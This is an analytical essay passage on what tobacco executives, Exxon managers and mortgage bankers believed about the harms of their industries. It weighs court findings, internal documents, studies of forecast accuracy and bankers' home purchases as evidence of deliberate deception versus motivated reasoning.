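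In 1954 a well-informed person could still honestly doubt the link between smoking and cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician, argued until his death in 1962 that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and cancer. He smoked a pipe and advised the British tobacco industry, so these interests may have influenced his view. But Kessler also found that the tobacco companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 while publicly denying it.

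A 1958 report is unusually good evidence of what people close to the industry thought. Three scientists from the British industry, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, spent about four weeks visiting tobacco companies, research institutes and scientific advisers in the United States and Canada. They reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, at least in the sense that it was an indispensable link in the chain of events leading to the disease. The three were writing for their own employers and had no reason to exaggerate the case against cigarettes. However, they had mostly talked to scientists, many of whom worked outside the companies. Chief executives could have learned the same thing by asking around, but the report does not show that any did.

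Four years later a Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, told his company that the evidence against cigarette smoke was overwhelming and the evidence in its defense was scant. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about nicotine research that its British parent company had commissioned. He wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. He thought it unlikely that anyone would prove smoke harmless, and he suggested voluntarily putting a warning on the packs. He also called the industry's joint research committee a public relations gesture.

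Brown & Williamson did not give the nicotine research to the Surgeon General's advisers, who were then preparing their report. The advisers concluded that smoking was a habit and not an addiction, a judgment that the Surgeon General's office did not reverse until 1988. The research had reached a company lawyer, who in 1963 correctly concluded, ahead of the government's scientists, that nicotine was addictive. He proposed a more honest policy, which the company did not adopt. He later headed the research body whose purpose he had frankly described.

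### Lawyers, special projects and closed laboratories

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded a good deal of genuine science, much of it on the general biology of cancer. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a mouse geneticist who had long stressed the role of heredity in cancer. He may well have been sincere in calling the case against smoking unproven. A company that wants the public to hear doubts can hire scientists who sincerely hold them.

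Lawyers were more directly involved in other research. Separate parts of Kessler's ruling cover their role in the council's "special projects" and the special accounts they controlled. According to the appeals court, the special projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses who could present them in lawsuits. Hans Selye, a scientist famous for his work on stress, received such money. Even sound research on stress or heredity can mislead people when companies use it to suggest that the cause of lung cancer is unknown. Putting lawyers in charge also benefited the companies because American law protects many communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure.

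Companies also shut down work that might hurt them. In 1970 Reynolds closed a laboratory known as the "Mouse House", where scientists were studying the effects of smoke on animals, and dismissed 26 researchers. At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine. The company had him withdraw a paper on the subject and in 1984 closed his laboratory.

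Firms also close laboratories for ordinary reasons, so evidence of what they expected the research to find is useful. Company documents at the trial described research on second-hand smoke as sensitive because the industry lacked "objective science" to support its position and its own studies might turn out badly. The companies then set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund such studies with an appearance of independence. People who expect research to go against them in effect reveal their own estimate of the risk, because someone who thinks a product is harmless should expect a careful study to clear it. She may worry about a fluke result, but she would expect flukes to be rare and would want the other results published.

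The companies' marketing of low-tar cigarettes is even harder to explain as wishful thinking, because they had studied the behaviour that made their claims false. Smokers who got less nicotine from each puff took more puffs, inhaled more deeply, covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or smoked more cigarettes, so they took in more nicotine and tar than the advertised figures implied. The appeals court describes internal documents showing that by the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies knew that these brands were unlikely to be any healthier. For a time they understood the problem better than regulators did, but they went on selling the brands as "health reassurance" to smokers who were thinking of quitting.

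Executives and lawyers at the tobacco companies had already been warned and decided which research the public would see, whereas in the gas heater example, subordinates softened a warning before it reached the boss.

### Seven chief executives under oath

On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The Washington Post Magazine (1999) recounts that each said he did not believe that tobacco caused cancer, that his company manipulated nicotine levels or that nicotine was addictive. "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," said William Campbell of Philip Morris. James Johnston of Reynolds said that cigarettes and nicotine did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction".

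Many viewers thought the seven executives were lying when they testified that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Under some older definitions, an addictive drug had to intoxicate its users, and an executive who settled on one of those could deny that nicotine was addictive and feel truthful. Kunda's point about traits with several definitions also applies to "addictive". The words "I believe" would also make a deliberate lie harder to prosecute, since a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive had been thinking. The Justice Department investigated the testimony and charged none of the seven with perjury.

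Johnston was more forthcoming about disease in an interview. He raised the question of whether the risk factors were significant and answered, "You bet they are." He said that smoking might cause disease but that this was not clear in a rigorous scientific sense. He also said that only one smoker in 20 gets lung cancer. The United States had about 46 million adult smokers at the time, so by his own figure some 2.3 million of them would get it. He was demanding a standard of proof that, in his view, four decades of research had not met, and he was paid more than $955,000 in 1993. His statements are consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with deliberate deception worded to limit legal risk.

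The seven executives also told the subcommittee that they would rather their own children did not smoke. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they privately considered smoking dangerous, because the companies' official position was that smoking was only for adults, and parents discourage many things they consider only slightly dangerous.

There is more evidence about one of the seven, Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson. Marie Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996) describes how Jeffrey Wigand, the company's head of research, read a report in late 1992 that coumarin, an additive in one of its pipe tobaccos, caused tumours in rats and mice. Wigand said he told Sandefur, who answered that removing the additive would affect sales. Wigand then asked the company's toxicologist for a supporting memo, but the toxicologist refused. If Wigand's account is right, the chief executive heard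 the warning in person and simply put sales first. But the company had since dismissed Wigand, which gave him a grievance, and without a memo there is little evidence to check his account against.

### What Kessler's ruling established about intent

The government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under civil racketeering law. Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. She found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers by denying that smoking caused disease, that it was addictive and that they controlled nicotine levels to keep it addictive. She also found that they had misrepresented light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people, and had suppressed research and documents.

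Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also treated one manufacturer, Liggett, differently because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had cooperated with the authorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the penalties as minor, since an appeals court had already ruled out taking the companies' past profits. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrective statements, which finally ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

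The companies' best argument was that the court had not found fraudulent intent in any individual. In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) maintained that nobody had alleged or found that any individual "said anything they believed to be false". Altria Group, Philip Morris's parent company, asked in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a corporation could intend fraud when no particular person in it did.

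Information filtering within a company can look like lying to an outsider. Suppose a chemist finds that smoke causes tumours and files a report, and a press officer who has never seen it writes that no such evidence exists. Neither employee has lied, but an outsider who later compares the two documents would see a company that "knew" one thing and said another.

That does not explain the tobacco case well. Executives of the manufacturers sat on the boards of the trade bodies that issued the denials, and the two groups' senior officials were in frequent contact. Yeaman understood both the science and the public strategy. The appeals court upheld the main findings of fraud against the manufacturers, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to take the case. But the ruling is mainly about the companies and does not settle what each chief executive believed when he spoke.

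### How people in the industry justified their work

A few weeks before the hearing, Roger Rosenblatt (1994) wrote in the New York Times Magazine about his interviews with Philip Morris executives. In his account, the executives confronted the accusation that they were responsible for deaths and rejected it, contrary to the common view that they must be in denial. They told him that their product was legal, that the government that put warnings on the packs also subsidised tobacco farmers, and that they were really promoting freedom of choice.

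An executive could make all of these arguments while accepting every word of the Surgeon General's reports. Rosenblatt's interviews therefore suggest that some of these people accepted that cigarettes were dangerous and were willing to sell them anyway, which is closer to calculated risk-taking than to self-deception, though their customers bore most of the risk. But they were speaking on the record to a journalist, with lawsuits pending, and could hardly have admitted to more. A few years later, while the industry was negotiating a legal settlement, Steven Parrish of Philip Morris told PBS that there were health risks and that "everybody knows that". The evidence against smoking had been strong for decades, but the companies' legal position had changed.

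Private statements are more useful, and some sound sincere. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* draws on a consultancy's report about managers at British American Tobacco. The managers resented the public debate and felt that critics' "views" were being treated as facts. They also complained that governments treated makers of drinks and cars more gently. If they had known the company's public position was false, they might have dropped it when speaking to a consultant their own company had hired, but they repeated it. They might also have been careful because the consultant reported to their bosses.

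The psychologist Albert Bandura calls this kind of self-justification moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement*, he explains that people normally hold back from conduct that breaks their own standards because they would condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement switches off that self-condemnation, so they can do harm and still think well of themselves. It differs from motivated reasoning because a person can do it while judging the danger accurately. The two overlap when people protect their conscience by disputing that the harm exists.

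White, Bandura and Bero's *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) examined internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. It coded the texts for the different ways people morally disengage and found all but one of them in every industry. The tobacco industry provides an example of each broad type.

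| Type of moral disengagement | Example from tobacco |
|---|---|
| Claiming a worthy purpose | Philip Morris executives said they were promoting freedom of choice |
| Sanitising the harm | The public relations firm wrote "you-know-what" for cancer |
| Displacing or spreading responsibility | Executives pointed to the government's subsidies for tobacco farmers |
| Minimising or disputing the harm | Companies called the link with cancer an open question |
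| Making a flattering comparison | Managers compared cigarettes with drinks and cars |
| Disparaging critics or blaming victims | Executives testified that smokers had the information and made their own choice |

The study shows how similar the excuses were in quite different businesses. It shows less about what people in those businesses believed, since a public relations writer can produce any of these arguments for customers without feeling a need for them herself. The study also covered only industries that had harmed people. Makers of harmless products presumably flatter themselves and complain about critics too, so without a comparison group it is hard to say how much more the makers of harmful ones do it.

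There seem to be no reliable published figures on how many tobacco staff smoked, and the anecdotes conflict. A former model for Winston cigarettes recalled a Reynolds executive telling him that they only sold the stuff, while Geoffrey Bible, who ran Philip Morris from 1994, was a smoker. Smoking is also weak evidence that an executive thought cigarettes were safe, because nicotine is addictive, as Yeaman wrote in 1963, and someone who smokes two packs a day may be unable to stop. Refusing to smoke is only slightly stronger evidence of the opposite belief, because most American adults did not smoke either.

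In November 1993 Philip Morris gave its recruiters of business graduates a confidential set of answers to common questions. *MBA Recruiting Talking Points/Q&A* (Suter, 1993) told them not to let it out of the building. Applicants who found the company's answers unconvincing could work elsewhere, so those who joined would have been more comfortable with the business from the start, before a salary could influence their beliefs. *Tobacco or Healthy Children* calls the industry unethical but suggests that many of its workers have a "blind spot" and see a thriving firm that treats its staff well. It also notes that there has been little research on educating them about the damage.

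Deception and rationalisation can occur in the same document. A 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal contains the sentence "Doubt is our product", which describes a strategy that oil companies also used. Its author admitted that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people, but he hoped that a public controversy would give it a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". He planned to create doubt, but he may have believed that he was correcting an injustice.

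### How litigation selects the evidence

The people who selected these papers had aims of their own. The New York Review of Books describes how a man named Williams, despite a confidentiality agreement, secretly copied several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson memos because their contents outraged him. The memos reached Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco, whose library put them online after the company failed to stop it in court. Later releases were much larger, but lawyers searched them for evidence that would win cases, and the exhibits at Kessler's trial numbered about a thousandth of the documents now public. A consortium of scholars at the same university wrote *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (2026) to show how industry documents can help design strategies against the companies.

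A collection of 14 million documents is bound to contain some damaging sentences. If only one document in 10,000 contained a shocking remark that did not reflect what people at the company generally believed, there would still be 1,400 of them. A quotation from one employee can therefore prove that somebody knew, but not that most of his colleagues did. The 1958 report has less of this problem because it describes everyone its writers met, including the one who disagreed. Yeaman's memo is also strong evidence, because of his position and because his company then acted to keep the research private.

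The selection of surviving documents also favoured the companies. Kessler found that their employees and lawyers had destroyed documents and concealed research, and people who expect a lawsuit tend to discuss sensitive matters by telephone rather than in writing. The surviving files may therefore understate what the most careful executives knew and overstate how many of their colleagues knew it.

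The same problem affects comparisons with other industries. An unusually large amount of tobacco companies' private correspondence is public, and the European Environment Agency points out that outsiders have no similar view into most corporate sectors. This makes it hard to tell whether tobacco companies were unusually dishonest.

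## Oil companies and their own climate forecasts

From the late 1970s, scientists at the American oil company Exxon told its managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, the company told the public that nobody could be sure. Campaigners sum up the contrast in the slogan "Exxon knew". Many of the scientists' warnings were numerical forecasts, so researchers can check their accuracy, but they have more difficulty establishing whether the company's leaders believed the forecasts.

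### What the scientists told management

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), use internal documents to trace warnings about global warming within Exxon. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's Management Committee a graph in which the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. predicted a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years. Like most scientists at the time, Black expected the planet to warm, though some expected it to cool.

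In 1982 Exxon's research arm circulated a confidential briefing on the greenhouse effect widely among managers. It included a graph of a temperature forecast that Exxon scientists had made for a Corporate Planning Department exercise, so interest in the subject was not limited to the research arm. A manager showed the same graph at an internal conference two years later.

Exxon's scientists also did original research. With academic colleagues, they modelled how the oceans delay warming by storing heat. In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, company scientists estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced that scientists had detected a human effect on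 the climate.

Exxon's scientists were open with colleagues about what they did not know. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1982 company document whose writer saw "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and thought it unlikely that anyone would detect a trend before 1995. The same writer still gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1°C.

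### How good the forecasts were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts of both temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside work.

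The simplest check was to compare the forecast warming per decade with the warming that thermometers recorded up to 2019. But a forecaster can understand the climate well and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. So the researchers also calculated how much warming each forecast implied for a given amount of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide,

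extra forcing = 5.35 × ln(new level ÷ old level)

and the warming that a forecast implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide is

3.7 × forecast warming ÷ extra forcing

Suppose a forecaster expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and temperatures to rise by 0.6°C. That increase in carbon dioxide adds about 1.0 watt per square metre of forcing, and a doubling adds about 3.7, so her forecast implies about 2.2°C of warming per doubling. Researchers can compare that figure with the one estimated from observations, even if carbon dioxide never reached 410 parts per million.

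A forecast passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of error. Of the 16 forecasts, 10 passed on warming per decade (63%) and 12 passed after an adjustment for forcing (75%). Some of the 16 were high and low versions of a single forecast. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade (83%) and 9 of 12 passed after the adjustment (75%).

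This test is kind to vague forecasts, because a wide margin of error is hard to miss. The researchers therefore also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of somebody who assumes that temperatures will not change:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the forecast ÷ typical error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100%. If the world warms steadily by 0.20°C a decade and a forecaster predicted 0.26°C, her errors are 30% as large as those of someone who predicted no change, so she scores 70%. The 1982 forecast narrowly failed the pass-or-fail test but scored 82% for skill on warming over time. The forecast Black presented in 1977 was much too high and scored −49% after the adjustment for forcing, so managers would have done better to assume no warming.

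For comparison, Supran and colleagues used scores that other researchers had published in 2020 for 18 academic and government models.

| Measure | 16 Exxon forecasts | 18 academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C ± 0.04 | 0.19°C ± 0.03 |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, adjusted for forcing | 67% | 69% |

The 12 forecasts from models that Exxon scientists built or ran themselves did slightly better, at 72% and 75%. The predictions that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time. Two of the 18 outside models were also among Exxon's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

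Exxon's scientists therefore knew about as much as their peers, but people who doubted them were not necessarily dishonest. A manager who read the 1982 briefing had not seen the four decades of temperatures that have since confirmed most of the forecasts. Similarity to outside models is better evidence of what a well-informed person could believe at the time than later accuracy is. Both sets of forecasts had uncertainty ranges that excluded zero warming. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares, but they did not invent the scoring method.

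### What newspaper readers saw

For decades Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space on the opinion page of the New York Times for "advertorials", advertisements written like editorials. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared 36 of these with the company's papers and internal documents. Among the texts that took a position on whether humans were warming the planet, 83% of peer-reviewed papers and 80% of internal documents accepted that they were, but only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt.

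The IPCC first concluded in 1990 that the planet was warming and in 1995 that humans were responsible. To allow for honest uncertainty, Supran and Oreskes did not hold it against the company if a writer doubted either conclusion in or before the year the IPCC reached it.

ExxonMobil objected that the study treated two companies as one, since Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999 and the earlier advertorials were Mobil's. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes widened their search to 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt about human-caused warming and 21% accepted it. The merged company ran 16 of these, all from 2000 onwards, and 12 of the 16 expressed doubt. Mobil, like Exxon, knew about climate science. From 1991 it gave a Columbia University laboratory $25,000 a year for climate research, partly so that its own scientists could learn from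 the experts.

After 2004, most advertorials accepted that climate change was a problem, but nearly all did so only by implication, for example by discussing how to cut emissions. None mentioned that climate change might leave oil and gas reserves stranded in the ground, a risk that company staff had raised in 24 other documents.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, so most are older than the advertorials. The published papers overlap more with the advertorials in time. Second, "doubt" covers a wide range of statements. In 1997 Mobil wrote of "a high degree of uncertainty over the timing and magnitude" of the effects, which was a fair comment. In another advertorial that year, Mobil said that nobody yet knew what role man-made gases might play in warming, although the IPCC had found a human influence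 two years earlier.

### Exxon's defence

ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed research and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. That is a good answer to an accusation of secrecy, but Supran and Oreskes do not make one. They credit the company with advancing climate science, but object that tens or hundreds of people probably read a typical paper, while millions could see the company's advertorials.

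The company also says its critics cherry-pick quotations, and it has put internal documents online so that readers can judge for themselves. In some cases the criticism is fair. Critics often quote a 1979 warning of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but the writer was summarising what he called "the most widely held theory". The surviving sample is selective too, since 28 of the 32 internal documents appear in a collection published by journalists at Inside Climate News. Supran and Oreskes tried to avoid picking quotations by classifying every document in their sample, including those ExxonMobil had offered in its defence.

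Finally, the company stresses how uncertain the science was. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents* quotes the spokesman Alan Jeffers as saying it was "not a credible thesis" that Exxon had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists. He is right, but the 2023 study found only that Exxon knew as much as those scientists did. Uncertainty is a reasonable defence of what Exxon said in 1982, but a poor one of a company report from 2000, with a preface by the chief executive Lee Raymond, which denied that science could "confirm that fossil fuel use has led to any significant global warming". Exxon's leading climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had already contributed to the 1995 IPCC report that found a human influence on the climate.

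### What the courts have decided

ExxonMobil's best-known court victory was over New York State, which accused it in 2018 of lying to shareholders about its "proxy cost" of carbon, an assumed price that the company used in internal accounts to prepare for future climate regulations. After a trial in 2019, the judge ruled that the state had not proved its case, an outcome that Insurance Journal (2020) calls a crucial win for Exxon. He did not decide whether the company's advertorials had misled the public or what its executives believed about global warming, so neither this ruling nor one against Exxon would establish whether the company deceived people about climate science.

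Massachusetts brought a broader case against ExxonMobil in 2019. The Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* lists claims that the company misled investors about climate risks and consumers about its products, along with a claim about the proxy cost. In 2021 the court refused to dismiss the suit, which meant the allegations would support a legal claim if proven. In April 2026 the two sides were still arguing over what evidence ExxonMobil had to hand over.

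In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor. The companies argue that federal law bars claims under state law for harm from worldwide emissions. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and several justices asked whether the case had come to them too early (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The court had not ruled by the start of December. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

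Lower courts are letting some cases proceed. Multnomah County (2026), in Oregon, announced that a judge had rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss its suit. The suit includes a fraud claim and seeks over $51 billion. Like the Massachusetts ruling, this one does not decide whether anyone lied.

### What the executives believed

An accurate forecast from the research division does not show that the chief executive accepted it. Raymond took over Exxon in 1993, 16 years after Black briefed the Management Committee, and companies lose knowledge as people retire. But Exxon still employed climate scientists, so he could easily have found out by asking them.

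Raymond may have sincerely disagreed with them. In 1999 he said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In a 2005 television interview he mentioned sunspots and the Earth's wobble, and said that many scientists disagreed with the IPCC. In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only if they can make a plausible case for it, and dissenting scientists supplied one. ExxonMobil funded some of that dissent, including a 2005 article that proposed the sun as an explanation for Arctic temperatures. The funding may be a sign that executives knew their case was weak, but people also fund researchers whom they consider right and unfairly ignored.

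A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. Like the tobacco industry's talk of selling doubt, this shows a plan to influence the public, but not that the writer thought the uncertainty was false. In a 2002 internal document, the writer complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" in playing down uncertainty. This is better evidence of real doubt because the writer was not addressing the public, though staff may also repeat the company line internally to please their superiors.

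Mobil's advertorials show the kind of double standard that motivated reasoning produces. They dismissed climate forecasts as too uncertain to act on, yet in 1996 Mobil predicted that international action to cut emissions was "likely to cause severe economic dislocations". Economic forecasts decades ahead are hardly more reliable than climate models. The double standard is also consistent with deception, since a copywriter could have written the same words without believing any of them.

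The company's doubts also shifted as the evidence grew. Raymond had questioned whether humans were warming the planet at all. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2012 that carbon dioxide would have a warming effect but that nobody could easily predict how large. Kunda's account would predict this shift toward questions that were still uncertain, but lawyers and publicists would probably have recommended it too.

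Tillerson repeated some of his doubts after he left ExxonMobil. In 2017, as the nominee for secretary of state, he told the Senate that he did not believe scientists agreed that greenhouse gases were the "key" factor in rising temperatures. This suggests that he had not only been repeating the company's position. But he was then seeking a job from Donald Trump, who had called global warming a hoax, so he had a new reason to keep that opinion.

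The files from the New York case may contain better evidence. thinc.blog's *Bombshell* (2023) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on summaries of those files, which covered e-mails between top executives and Tillerson's edits to speeches. The newspaper contrasted the company's public acceptance of climate change from 2006 with what happened in private. This contrast is compatible with sincere doubt, because executives who still questioned the science in private would have been insincere only when they accepted it in public.

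Planning decisions are often treated as proof that oil companies believed their climate forecasts, because a company presumably does not spend money on a danger it considers imaginary. Massachusetts alleges in its complaint that Exxon privately relied on climate models to prospect for fuel and protect its infrastructure. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the company, quotes a 1992 paper about drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The 1992 paper concluded that offshore operations would become "easier and less costly" if the ice thinned as predicted.

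Suppose raising an oil platform costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if the sea rose. Raising it makes sense as long as the chance of that damage is above 4%. An executive who approves the work doesn't consider the danger negligible, but he may still think the damage probably won't happen. His decision makes it hard to believe that he regarded the climate models as worthless, though he could have had anything from slight to serious doubts about how much the planet would warm.

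The clearest sign of knowing deception comes from ExxonMobil's advertising of fuel made from algae. A 2018 press release presented the fuel as a climate solution that the company would soon produce at scale. Regunberg quotes sworn testimony from Joseph Weissman, who worked on the algae programme, calling every clause "patently false" and adding, "I told them so." If the people who approved the release had heard him, they knowingly misled the public, but if he told only a supervisor who didn't pass the warning on, the executives may have believed their own advertising.

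## Bankers and the American housing bubble

House prices in America's largest cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by about a third. Banks that had bought and packaged home loans lost so much money that the financial system nearly collapsed in 2008. In the popular account, bankers knew that the loans were bad and sold them to investors who did not. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, wrote in 2011 that many knowledgeable executives "saw trouble and managed to avoid the train wreck". Oil executives have few chances to stake their savings on a climate forecast, but most mortgage bankers own a house, and what they paid for it and when they sold it are public.

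### How mortgage securitisation worked

In securitisation, a lender makes home loans and sells them to an investment bank, which pools a couple of thousand of them and sells investors rights to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. When borrowers default, the losses fall on the lowest tranche until it is wiped out, then on the next one up, so the top tranche can earn a high credit rating even if many of the loans are risky. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) gives an example in which the lower tranches make up 20% of the pool. If lenders recover half of what they are owed on each foreclosed home, 40% of the borrowers can lose their homes before the top tranche loses any money. Banks also combined 90 to 100 low-rated tranches from different pools into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which they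 divided into tranches in the same way. Many of the loans were subprime, which roughly means that the borrowers had poor credit records. While house prices rose, a borrower who was struggling to pay could sell the house or take out a new loan against it, but not once the house was worth less than the existing loan.

### Testing bankers' beliefs by the homes they bought

A trader who expects a crash may still praise mortgage securities because his bonus depends on selling them. When he buys a house for himself, nobody is paying him to sound optimistic, and he bears the loss if he is wrong. If he puts down 20%, a 20% fall in the price wipes out his deposit. Shares in his employer are a less reliable guide to his beliefs. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) point out in an early draft of their study of bankers' homes that selling such shares can look disloyal to bosses and colleagues.

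The published version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) drew its sample from the list of about 1,760 people who registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, in Las Vegas in early 2006. The researchers chose names at random but oversampled firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and the insurer AIG. They excluded people who dealt in car loans or credit cards, those who were not middle managers, and those they could not identify with certainty in public records. They went through 613 names to find 400 managers, most of them vice presidents or managing directors. They then used deeds, tax assessments and mortgage records to trace the homes each person owned, bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

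Plenty of Americans bought houses in 2005, so the managers' purchases mean little without a comparison. One control group was 400 stock analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose in the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The other control group represented the wealthy public and consisted of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and location.

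If the managers saw the crash coming, they could have sold a home or moved to a cheaper one between 2004 and 2006, which Cheng and colleagues call market timing. But moving is expensive, and even someone sure that prices will fall may not know when. So the researchers also looked for caution, which only required managers to avoid buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. They left first homes out of this test because people often buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they expect prices to do.

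| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
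| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed no sign of market timing or caution. If they had expected a crash, they should have bought second homes or more expensive homes less often than the other groups, but they did so more often in all three years. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clear exception is 2005, when managers made about seven more such purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts did, after adjusting for age and for how many in each group already owned several homes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the managers were not cautious than that they were unusually reckless.

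The managers were no more careful where the bubble was largest. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% and then fell by more than 40%, while New York had a milder boom and bust. In 2004 and 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, managers in the New York area made 5.5 more home purchases a year than analysts there. In Southern California the gap was almost 22, although that comparison includes only 52 people.

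These decisions cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what would have happened if he had kept the homes he owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had reduced the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 points for both analysts and lawyers. The researchers assumed that everyone started with enough cash to pay for all later purchases without borrowing, which makes the losses look small. When Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) halved that cash in an online appendix, the managers' loss from late 2006 to late 2010 grew from about 7% to 17.5%.

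Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities did worse on their own houses than managers whose firms invested in them. Trading cost the issuers 7.2 points and the investors 1.6. Any knowledge the issuers had of what was in the mortgage pools did not help them with their own houses, though in the popular account they should have known the most.

### Objections to the housing study

A home is also a place to live, and someone with a large bonus may want a beach house whatever he thinks of the market. Cheng and colleagues answer much of this objection. The analysts had bonuses too, although their incomes rose less. Managers who knew that their high incomes depended on a bubble should have bought cheaper homes relative to those incomes, but the average price they paid rose from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, much like the analysts'. Over the next two years, they also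 sold many of the homes they had bought in 2004–2006, so they had little time to use them. In the online appendix, the extra selling in 2007 and 2008 is concentrated among managers who changed or lost their jobs, which suggests that they had expected their incomes to last.

The managers also did not push more of the risk onto their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the analysts did, and they did not favour states where lenders can claim little beyond the house itself. Cheng and colleagues could not see the rest of the managers' finances, so some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, such as by shorting homebuilders' shares. They argue that such bets are costly and track the price of a particular house poorly, which makes them an unlikely explanation for hundreds of people but doesn't rule them out.

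A harder objection is that some people who certainly expected a crash also bought expensive homes. According to Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash*, the hedge fund manager John Paulson paid $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006, around the time he was betting against subprime mortgages. Steve Eisman, who also bet against them, bought a Manhattan apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman collapsed and later sold it for just over $5 million. So buying a house does not prove that the buyer expects prices to rise. But Paulson's bets made $15 billion, so the house was a trivial part of his wealth, while a vice president's home may be most of what he owns. A few famous cases also don't show whether pessimists as a group bought less than other people. Applying the same test to a larger sample of pessimists could settle that.

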